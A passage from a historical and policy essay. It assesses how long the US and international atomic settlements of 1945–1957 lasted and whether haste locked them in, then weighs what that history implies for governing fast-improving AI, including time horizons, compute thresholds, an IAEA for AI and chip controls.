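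This evidence is not conclusive. The British and French were competing against a design supplied with cheap American enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union also had submarines and enrichment plants, so the same military causes may have applied there. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years, so light water was not the obvious choice.

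The evidence for path dependence here is strong, and path dependence doesn't require that the worse design won. By the 1970s a company with a different reactor needed new fuel factories, newly trained operators and a regulator willing to assess it under rules written mostly for light water. France switched to light water in 1969 even though it had its own design and a state-owned utility.

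## How far the settlements lasted, and whether haste mattered

Laws and agencies can become as hard to replace as reactor designs, but it is less obvious when one has ended. The AEC closed in January 1975, but other federal agencies still do its work of licensing reactors and making bombs. Congress never repealed the arrangement under which a civilian agency keeps the bombs until the president orders their delivery to the military, though that agency now keeps almost none.

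### Three tests of endurance

Whether a settlement has lasted depends on which of these questions one asks:

- Text: does the law or treaty still contain the rule, in much the same words?
- Function: does somebody still do the job the drafters had in mind?
- Deciders: does the same office or body still have the last word?

A settlement's survival in law can differ from its survival in practice. The 1954 Act still contains the delivery rule from section 6 of the 1946 Act, but the rule no longer keeps weapons in civilian custody. No statute granted the president authority over the use of nuclear weapons, yet the president has held it since August 1945, apart from what Eisenhower delegated.

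Identifying a rule's function takes some judgement. The function of government ownership of all fissile material ended in 1964 if it was simply to hold title, but much of it survived if it was to keep bomb material out of the wrong hands, because Section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) preserved the AEC's authority to regulate the material, whoever owned it.

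The table applies the tests to eight settlements. Its figure for reactors comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), which counts 94 licensed power reactors at 54 sites, supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity.

| Settlement | Start | Main changes | State in 2026 | Text | Function | Same deciders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ownership of reactors | 1946 | Licences for companies from 1954 | Companies own most of the 94 licensed power reactors | No | Partly, through licences | No |
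| Government ownership of fissile material | 1946 | Private ownership from 1964 | Private owners need a licence | No | Partly, through licences | No |
| AEC | 1947 | Split in 1975 | NRC and Department of Energy | No | Yes, divided | Successor agencies |
| Civilian custody of weapons | 1946 | Transfers to the military, 1951–67 | Armed forces hold nearly all finished weapons | Yes | No | Yes, the president |
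| Presidential authority over use | 1945 | Written policy in 1948; advance delegation in the 1950s | President alone can order use | No statute | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted Data | 1946 | Easier release from 1954 | In force | Yes | Yes | Successor agency |
| Liability cap | 1957 | Industry takes over the government's share from 1975 | In force until the end of 2065 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Congress |
| IAEA | 1957 | Wider safeguards from 1971 and 1997 | Operating | Yes | Inspection yes, fuel bank barely | Yes, the Board |

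Only the liability cap passes all three tests outright, and even there different people now pay.

Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two agencies that inherited the AEC's work, date the separation of safety from promotion to 19 January 1975. That separation is also changing. In July 2026 the Department of Energy itself authorised a company to start up a test reactor in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026). At a House hearing in January 2026, critics objected to a requirement that the White House budget office approve every NRC rule, and alleged that the Department of Energy was improperly influencing the NRC. Supporters said the changes removed unnecessary obstacles. So the AEC's combination of duties is partly returning, although nobody has proposed reviving the AEC.

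Ownership of fissile material has changed more than Congress probably imagined in 1964. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was in advanced negotiations with companies that might turn surplus government plutonium into reactor fuel. In *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, Kovac (2026) reports that experts consider the plan risky and that the United States has no reactors of the type that uses such fuel.

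### Change without a revolution

Few of these changes came in a single dramatic break. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe four ways in which an institution can change little by little:

- Layering adds new rules to the old ones, as the IAEA's Board did with the Additional Protocol.
- Drift leaves a rule alone while circumstances change its effect, as when companies became interested in centrifuges and the definition of Restricted Data began to matter to private researchers.
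- Conversion puts an existing rule to a new use, as presidents did when they used their power to order deliveries of bombs to end civilian custody.
- Displacement removes a rule and puts another in its place, as Congress did in 1954 when it replaced the reactor monopoly with licences.

They also predict which kind will occur. If defenders of a rule can block changes, reformers will tend to add to it (layering) or let it drift. If the defenders are weak, reformers can replace the rule (displacement) or convert it. Drift and conversion are more likely when officials have a lot of freedom to interpret the rule, while layering and displacement are more likely when officials have little.

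The atomic examples fit this scheme well. No government had to accept the Additional Protocol, so the Board could only offer it as an extra agreement. The AEC could not stop a president from transferring bombs under a clause that let him act "as he deems necessary". The reactor monopoly had no defender strong enough to save it, and its wording left officials little room to let companies in by reinterpreting it. But it is easy to decide who had the power to block a change after learning whether it happened, so these examples support the theory only modestly.

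### Temporal leverage, with numbers

Capoccia and Kelemen use a ratio called temporal leverage to compare how long a decision's effects last with how long the window for making it was open. For American domestic law, the window was open for 360 days, or about a year, so each ratio is roughly the number of years the arrangement lasted: 8 for the reactor monopoly, 18 for the ownership of fissile material, 28 for the AEC and 80 so far for Restricted Data.

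The window could reasonably open on other dates. Drafting of the law that passed began with McMahon's bill in December 1945, 224 days before Truman signed it. Roosevelt and Bush first discussed postwar control in October 1941, and starting there would make the window 4.8 years long.

| Rule | Years it lasted | Ratio, window from December 1945 | Ratio, window from August 1945 | Ratio, window from October 1941 |
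|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor monopoly | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Ownership of fissile material | 18 | 29 | 18 | 3.8 |
| AEC | 28 | 46 | 28 | 5.9 |
| Restricted Data | 80 so far | 131 | 80 | 17 |

Changing the dates of the window changes every figure in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. All four rules came from one Act, so the speed at which Congress passed it can't explain the differences between them.

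Comparisons between different windows are less reliable. The IAEA took 3.6 years to negotiate and has lasted 69, a ratio of 19. If we count from Hiroshima, the window was twelve years long and the ratio drops to about 6. Both ratios are lower than the AEC's, even though the AEC has been gone for half a century. The liability cap's ratio is 23 if its window opened with the 1954 Act.

The end date can matter as much. The ratio for civilian custody is about 5 if custody ended when Truman first transferred complete weapons in 1951, and about 21 if it ended when the AEC gave up its last reserve in 1967. The ratio for presidential authority varies even more, depending on the window chosen. Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan on 10 August 1945, within a day of the attack on Nagasaki. The ratio is about 30,000 if that day was the window, and a little over 200 if the window was the four months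 the National Security Council took to write a policy in 1948.

Capoccia and Kelemen's full formula also counts how much the juncture changed the probability of the outcome, and an example with invented probabilities shows why that matters. Suppose the AEC's survival to 1975 had a probability of 0.3 at its lowest point and 0.8 after Congress acted. Strict atomic secrecy was already Army practice, so suppose its survival to 2026 went only from 0.6 to 0.8. The scores are then:

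AEC: (0.5 / 1.22) × ln 28 ≈ 1.4

Restricted Data: (0.2 / 1.22) × ln 80 ≈ 0.7

On these numbers, the 1945–46 window was twice as critical for the AEC as for Restricted Data, although Restricted Data has lasted almost three times as long. A rule can last eighty years even if the original decision mattered little, if people would have made the same rule anyway.

Using the ratio to study haste has a more basic problem. If Congress had passed the same Act in half the time, every figure would have doubled even though the rules lasted no longer. A high ratio for a quick decision is therefore not evidence that deciding quickly made it last.

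### Why some parts lasted

The most convincing explanation for why the settlements lasted is that the people who gain from a rule can often block its repeal. A president can veto any bill that limits presidential authority over nuclear weapons, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. Countries that sit almost permanently on the IAEA's Board have little reason to support a new agency in which they might not have a seat.

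The 1957 law that created the liability cap allows a closer comparison, because it contained two other provisions that Congress made in equal haste. One required public hearings on reactor applications, and the other gave the advisory committee on reactor safety a legal basis. The cap helped the industry, while the other two could slow it down. Congress has kept extending the cap. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports, a House subcommittee approved bills to drop the hearing requirement for uncontested applications and to make the advisory committee get the NRC's approval before certain reviews. Still, public hearings have lasted almost seventy years with little help from the industry, so a provision can last without a powerful beneficiary.

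A powerful ally isn't always enough to preserve an institution. Congress broke up the AEC even though it had one in the Joint Committee. Mahoney and Thelen argue that an institution's beneficiaries can't rely on its age and have to keep gathering political support for it. The AEC, which was under attack over safety by the early 1970s, seems a good example of an agency whose political support declined.

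Secrecy helps a rule survive by hiding its drawbacks. A researcher can't complain that the government withheld a useful result if she doesn't know it exists. The public could hardly debate Eisenhower's advance delegation of nuclear authority, because the documents stayed secret until 1998. But secrecy doesn't protect a rule from people who can see its drawbacks. Generals had clearance to see how civilian custody delayed them, and they complained about it until it ended. Companies also knew that secrecy was keeping them out of the reactor business, even without knowing the secrets, and Congress loosened the rules for them in 1954.

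Industries can also come to depend on a rule. Utilities built the American reactor fleet on the understanding that their liability was limited, and removing that limit now would alarm their lenders and insurers. But an industry can outgrow a rule. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Lyndon Johnson (1964) presented the end of compulsory government ownership as a recognition of how far nuclear electricity had advanced. To make the change, Congress repealed one section of the law and amended fourteen others (U.S. Code, 2010). This illustrates path dependence, since many other rules had come to rely on the one being repealed, but it caused little delay once the industry and the government both wanted the change.

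The last explanation is that nobody has to reopen the question. Restricted Data has no expiry date, so it continues unless somebody assembles a majority against it. The power to extend the liability cap to new reactors does expire, and Congress has had to renew it repeatedly, but this has put little pressure on the cap because Congress can renew the power without reconsidering the cap. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the latest extension was part of a general appropriations act, and Beyond Nuclear, a group opposed to nuclear power, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress passed it "without a single hearing".

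Of the four explanations, the power to block repeal accounts for the most cases. Defenders of presidential authority and the liability cap had that power, but the main defender of civilian custody could only ask the president to change his mind. Secrecy and dependent industries preserved some settlements and weakened others, depending on whether the people a settlement disadvantaged could see how it affected them and had influence.

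### The argument from haste to lock-in

People who worry about hurried decisions often make an argument like this about the atomic settlements:

1. Governments decided faster than they would have without the pressure of events.
2. With more time, they would have decided differently.
3. The decisions then became progressively harder to change.
4. They became harder to change because governments had made them quickly.

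The first three statements support the modest conclusion that haste determined which arrangements governments chose, and that something else preserved them. The stronger claim, that governments were locked in because they hurried, also requires the fourth.

Governments hurried in some cases. The Soviet Union set up its atomic committee within fourteen days of Hiroshima, and senators wrote the definition of Restricted Data within weeks of learning about the Canadian spy ring. But Congress spent ten months on the 1946 Act, and the negotiations for the IAEA were slow.

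It is harder to show that more time would have led to different or better decisions. If Congress had passed McMahon's bill of December 1945 at once, scientists would have been free to publish basic research, so in this case delay led to a stricter rule. Waiting until 1950 would probably have made it stricter still, because by then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and British police had arrested Fuchs.

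The break with Britain is the best example of haste doing harm. Congress cut off a wartime partner without knowing what Roosevelt had promised it, and took twelve years to fully restore the exchange of weapon designs. A longer inquiry might have uncovered the promises, but only if someone in the executive branch had mentioned them, so secrecy was at least as much to blame as haste.

Some of the decisions became harder to change, but others did not. Congress gave up the reactor monopoly after eight years, a period that spanned two presidents and the start of an arms race. Long survival also doesn't prove that a rule has become hard to change. The Supreme Court's protection for commissioners lasted about ninety years before six justices ended it in a single ruling, described in CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

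That leaves the claim that speed itself made the arrangements last, and the evidence for it is poor. The 1946 Act produced both the reactor monopoly, the shortest-lived rule in the leverage table, and Restricted Data, the longest-lived. The first peacetime institutions of five countries show no pattern either:

| Country | Days from Hiroshima to the founding text | Body or person in charge | Years it lasted |
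|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 14 | Special Committee | 8 |
| France | 73 | CEA | 81 so far |
| United States | 360 | AEC | 28 |
| Canada | 390 | Atomic Energy Control Board | 54 |
| Britain | 457 | Minister of Supply | 8 |

The fastest and slowest arrangements both lasted about eight years, whereas the figures in the final column should fall from top to bottom if speed made institutions last. Five countries are too few to rule out a weak effect, but a strong one should be visible. The IAEA is also evidence against a strong effect, since its founders took years to agree on it and it is still operating. The long negotiation may even have helped it last by giving the Soviet Union and India time to join the drafting and so acquire a stake in the result.

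The Cold War alone, rather than the events of 1945, might explain why these rules lasted. For more than forty years the United States had a nuclear rival, which gave every administration a fresh reason to keep weapon designs secret and to leave the president free to order a quick response. Fioretos, a political scientist at Temple University, warns that too much attention to a dramatic juncture can hide the actual reasons for what came later. If Congress had not passed a secrecy law in 1946, it would very likely have passed one after the first Soviet test.

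Restricted Data and the president's sole authority have both outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years, so Cold War rivalry can't be the whole reason they lasted. Yet the government's largest release of nuclear information since 1945 came within a few years of the Soviet collapse, which suggests that the rivalry was a reason for some of the secrecy. The collapse is only a partial test, since Russia still has thousands of warheads, China's arsenal is growing, and the original reason has therefore not disappeared. The Cold War probably explains why the United States had strict secrecy for so long, and the decisions of 1946 probably explain its unusual form, in which ideas across a whole subject are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them.

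Finally, people notice the institutions that survived. Four of the eight settlements in the first table still operate in roughly their original form: presidential authority, Restricted Data, the liability cap and the IAEA. But governments made other choices in the same years that few people now remember. The UNAEC lasted six years, the ban on sharing weapon designs with Britain twelve, the death penalty for betraying Restricted Data twenty-three and the Joint Committee thirty-one. Adding these four lowers the share of survivors from a half to a third. Adding other survivors, such as the civilian design of weapons, would raise it again, so neither fraction means much. A proper test would need a complete list of the atomic rules that governments adopted between 1945 and 1957, whether or not they lasted, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

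## What the speed of 1945 to 1957 implies for artificial intelligence

There is little evidence that haste made the atomic settlements last. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) usually draw a different lesson from the period, about being prepared. Their argument has four steps:

1. The bombing of Hiroshima opened a short window in which governments considered arrangements they would normally have dismissed.
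2. Some of the choices they made then lasted for decades.
3. AI may change faster than governments can respond to it.
4. People should therefore have plans for AI ready before a similar window opens.

Zaidi and Dafoe support the first step with the first of their nine lessons, that ideas which "would normally appear naive or extreme" can become official policy in the right circumstances. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, and writes that such technologies "can create brief windows where ambitious governance proposals become politically viable". Some writers think the window for AI is already open. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt the training of very powerful AI models, and urge them to prepare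 "before the window for effective intervention closes".

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. The "country of geniuses" is his phrase for a data centre full of extremely capable systems.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Running an AI model of a given ability has been getting about ten times more efficient each year. The computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If those trends continued until AI did as much research as people do, AI research effort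 would grow at least 25-fold a year from that point. They conclude that this could produce "a century of technological progress over just a few years".

To show what that might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

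If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about an uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people need as much time to think as before and legislatures keep their old timetables. They compare it to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Suppose technology had moved ten times as fast after Hiroshima while Congress still took 360 days to pass the Atomic Energy Act. The Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb around 1 January 1946, twelve days after McMahon introduced the bill. The United States would have tested a hydrogen bomb in late April, five weeks before the Senate voted. By the time Truman signed the Act, the country would have had well over a thousand warheads instead of fewer than ten.

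That timetable is hard to believe for the bomb itself. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to building and running plants, and smarter researchers would not have made concrete set faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow experiments, though they also expect an industrial expansion. The example fits software better, because a new version needs no new factory if the computers already exist.

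### How far AI could move while legislators work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, provides one way to measure the difference in speed. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

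If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, it would grow over *d* days by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/110. The table applies this formula to the intervals from the atomic chronology.

| Interval | Days | Doublings | Growth | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act | 360 | 3.3 | About 10-fold | Six or seven working weeks |
| Hiroshima to the UNAEC vote | 511 | 4.6 | About 25-fold | Four working months |
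| Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA's Statute | 1,329 | 12.1 | Over 4,000-fold | Nearly sixty working years |
| Hiroshima to the IAEA's Statute | 4,375 | 39.8 | About a trillion-fold | Over ten billion working years |

On these figures, models could go from doing about three days' work when Congress takes up a bill to more than six weeks' work by the time the president signs it. A rule written for the earlier models might be badly wrong for the later ones.

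The last row is nonsense, included to show that the table is an illustration and not a forecast. No trend doubles forty times without interruption. Even over shorter periods, the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over 511 days, a doubling time of 1.8 months would bring growth of about 600-fold, and one of 7.2 months only fivefold. A change of that size is quite possible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

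A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular, but that is weak support for extending it to tasks that last months.

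Ordinary work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of five doublings, or about eighteen months. That would give legislators more time without changing the rate of progress. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so AI's performance on real work is also improving more slowly than its benchmark results.

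Progress also varies by task and has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The table may also make the 1940s look slower than they were. Between the end of 1946 and the end of 1957, the total yield of the American stockpile grew almost 100,000-fold, doubling about every eight months for eleven years. Yield and task length measure different things, so the two rates don't show which technology mattered more. But atomic officials were regulating a technology that changed quickly, and some of their rules still lasted.

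### A window without a Hiroshima

A common objection to the first step is that AI has had no single event like the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the differences between the cases, and Hatz reports that several critics contrast the lack of agreement about AI's risks with the response to Hiroshima. In 2023, Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist then on OpenAI's board, was already asking whether the world had to wait for a catastrophe. "Can we not skip that step?" she said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*

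The atomic years suggest that governments can sometimes act on a danger before it causes a disaster. The negotiations that produced the IAEA began with a speech in December 1953, eight years after the last use of an atomic bomb in war. Governments were frightened of hydrogen bombs, which they had seen only in tests. They have also begun to act on AI without a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a hotline through which the United States and China can report incidents. These steps are small compared with the proposals of 1946, but governments also had a narrower choice in 1953 than in 1946.

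A shock can also push governments in a bad direction. After the spy scandal of February 1946, the secrecy law grew stricter. An AI disaster that made good regulation possible would probably make careless regulation possible too.

People in 1946 were more divided over the risks of the atomic bomb than it now appears. Almost everyone agreed that a bomb could destroy a city, but they disagreed about whether the greater danger was the bomb or the Soviet Union, and about whether the American monopoly would last four years or twenty. The dispute over AI is more basic, because people disagree about what the systems themselves might do. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accident risks from AI are subtler and depend more on theory. This makes it harder to agree on a treaty's purpose, but it matters less for a rule that only requires companies to test and report.

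### Private owners and a billion users

The difference in ownership weakens the comparison more. In August 1945 the Army controlled the American plants, so Congress could reorganise the whole industry by moving it from one part of the government to another. Private companies develop most AI, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If Congress took AI into public ownership as it did fissile material, it would seize businesses from their shareholders and disrupt products that people use every day. Fewer choices are therefore probably politically possible than in 1945, even after a shock.

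The better precedents may be the American laws of 1954 and 1957, which let companies own reactors under licence and limited their liability for accidents. Hatz finds a growing number of studies that use nuclear licensing, accident reporting and liability law as models for AI safety rules, and calls these studies quite optimistic. But Congress wrote those laws before the industry had many customers, so it could set conditions before companies built reactors, whereas AI companies have already built their products.

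Supporters of the analogy reply that only a few companies matter for the most advanced systems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest firms, because no one else can afford to train a leading model. This argument works well for the training of new models, but less well after a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy and alter the model.

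Concentration also leaves a few private individuals with great power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, because in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions. Gibbons also points out that a nuclear weapon kills within the hour, while the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it on a large scale.

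There is no time for a hearing while missiles are in the air, but a company can wait some weeks for outsiders to test a model before releasing it. A regulator can therefore arrange for a second person's consent much more easily for AI than for nuclear retaliation. However, voters can remove a president, while the head of a company answers mainly to its board and shareholders.

### Rules that go out of date

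The argument's second step, that early choices last, holds for only some of the atomic settlements. The Act of 1946 created both the reactor monopoly and Restricted Data, and few people could have guessed that Restricted Data would outlast the monopoly. With AI, a further worry is that a rule could remain in force after the technology has made it useless.

The atomic rules that stayed useful were mostly tied to uranium and plutonium. Bombs became thousands of times more powerful, but they all still needed fissile material, so inspectors could keep counting the same substances. Rules about particular equipment became outdated more easily. Inspectors in Iraq missed a programme that used an enrichment method thought to be obsolete, and the Additional Protocol had to extend inspections to centrifuge manufacturing.

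Many proposals for AI set a threshold of computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply before anyone knows what the model can do. But Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year.

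The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. If that amount had also fallen threefold each year, it would have dropped below 1 kilogram in two years and to about 33 grams in five, which is less than the measurement error at a large plant. Inspectors would have had to give up or measure something else.

People usually reply that the threshold can be updated, but how well that works depends on who updates it. The European Commission can change its numbers without returning to the full Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that panels of experts review the limits regularly. Delegating technical details seems sensible, but the AEC used similar freedom to approve the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts. Lowering a threshold would also bring more companies under regulation, which those companies would resist.

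### Whether advance plans would help

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that better AI will help governments solve some of the problems AI creates, but they think others will arise before that help arrives, which is a reason to prepare early. They also stress delays that intelligence can't remove. New treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject before they can make decisions about it.

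Their most interesting argument is that uncertainty about who will win may give rivals a reason to share. Suppose that the United States and China each had an even chance of reaching very advanced AI first, and that the winner could take everything. Both might prefer a binding promise to share, because most people would rather have a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources than a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make the promise.

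Bohr's advice in 1944 resembles this argument, since he wanted to talk to the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. It is less clear that anyone could have made the promise binding. If a country can gain everything by breaking an agreement, signing early doesn't remove the temptation, so the two countries would still need a way to check on each other and enforce the deal.

The atomic record gives mixed support for preparing plans in advance. The War Department was the best prepared, with a bill drafted before Hiroshima, but the bill failed. Only insiders had seen the draft, which was one reason it looked like an attempt to rush Congress. The five consultants who designed an international authority in 1946 started with almost nothing and finished in little more than seven weeks. If experts can write a detailed plan that quickly, a lack of ready plans is probably not what holds governments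 back.

Early plans can also be wrong, as was the reliance of some American planners on denatured fuel in 1946. Amodei admits to a similar problem with AI: while its radical effects lay in the future, nobody knew what form they would take, so even people who wanted the right policies found them hard to design.

Preparation looks more valuable for things that take years to build. The IAEA needed 14 years from its founding to get safeguards that covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, and another 26 to extend them beyond declared material. During that time it trained inspectors, developed instruments and learned from its failures. An AI agency would need people who can test models and some way to check how large data centres are used. Governments can start on both without agreeing on a treaty, and the work would be useful under most of the laws they might later pass.

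Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is close to a single observation, because one large accident could have changed how it ended. They therefore recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and responded to information, and putting less weight on the outcome. Under that approach, one of the more useful facts for AI is that Truman trusted a forecast of Soviet progress from the general who controlled the information.

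### An IAEA for AI

The best-known idea borrowed from the atomic period is an international inspectorate. In 2023 OpenAI called for "something like" the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would help countries gain access to AI and check that companies follow safety rules. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants a body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA.

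The central method of nuclear safeguards is accounting for material, which works because nuclear material is physical. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, careful accounts may reveal the loss. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector could compare every record with every computer and find nothing missing. This is a strong reason to think that accounting won't work for the models themselves, though inspectors might still count the computers.

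Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most countries value the IAEA for its help with things like radiotherapy and power stations. He doubted that countries would need an agency to obtain the benefits of AI. Gomes, however, cites research suggesting that they might, since only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and only 30 of those have the specialised chips used for AI. An agency that offered access to computing power could give poorer countries a reason to join. This offer would do little to persuade the United States or China, which have plenty of chips and are the countries that most need inspecting.

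Much of the criticism in Hatz's review concerns enforcement, where the IAEA has been weakest. The agency can report a violation, but it can't force a government to admit inspectors, as Iran has shown since 2025. An AI agency would have the same difficulty with governments and would also have to deal with companies.

### Chips as the new fissile material

Because software is hard to track, many proposals concentrate on hardware. Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if they accepted inspection. The concentration of the supply chain would help. By Belfield's count, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on between one and three companies. The American consultants of 1946 hoped for similar power over uranium, but it turned out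 to be too widespread.

Controls on fissile material worked as well as they did because no one can make a bomb without it. Chips are less of a barrier because they give off no radiation to detect, and someone with older chips can compensate by using more of them. Gomes describes an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about seven months. The Chinese company DeepSeek, working under export restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it said rivalled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost.

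The larger gap in the analogy is that a few bombs can use up the enriched uranium a country obtains, but a country that obtains a model trained on the chips can run it indefinitely and give it away. Controls on chips could slow the training of the most powerful new systems, and that delay may be very valuable, but the controls can't recall a system that already exists.

Hatz also cites a hopeful study of arms control verification by Mauricio Baker. It concludes that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have handled, provided that countries develop the methods in advance and concentrate on hardware. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that governments need a complete plan.

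### Secrecy in AI research

American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. No law does this for AI research, but companies keep their own secrets, which already limit what the public can learn. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence for its study of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

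Anthropic's reason is serious. A method for speeding up AI research could be the kind of specific, hard-won fact that atomic secrecy protected best. But legislators also need to know how fast AI is improving, because the case for urgent laws depends on that pace.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers of its study at least know where the gaps are. This is better than the early atomic arrangements, under which even war planners had to guess the size of the stockpile.

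Secrecy is also a poor way to stay ahead for long. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz summarises, argues that the main ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. Ord therefore rejects leaving AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because the leader would have too little time to do it.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

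In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the competition in AI "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Belfield prefers a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments, which would train the most advanced models at a few secure sites.

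The Manhattan Project succeeded partly because the government was the only customer and wanted one product. It could spend whatever the work required and didn't have to sell anything. An AI project would start with companies that already lead the field and earn money from it, so the government would mostly add money, security and control. A race also tends to continue after the original reason for it is gone. Fear of a German bomb started the American effort, and the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

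Congress cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946 despite Roosevelt's promises. If a joint AI project relied on an understanding between leaders, a later Congress could cut off allies in the same way. The partners Belfield describes would need a treaty or statute that bound the United States from the beginning, and enough chips of their own that the United States would lose a lot by excluding them.

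### The deadlines of late 2026

Amodei has proposed reducing the difference in speed by slowing AI down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In a second essay, at the end of November, he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development.

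The limit on self-improvement includes a waiting period before a company can use a new model for research on the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

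At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons grow by about 9 per cent in 14 days and by roughly 45 to 75 per cent in 60 to 90 days. The waiting period wouldn't stop that growth, since a company could go on with other work. It would give outside evaluators time to test a model and warn someone, but Congress wouldn't have time to do much about the warning, because even 90 days is only a quarter of the time the Atomic Energy Act took. The law would therefore have to specify in advance who can extend the wait, and on what evidence.

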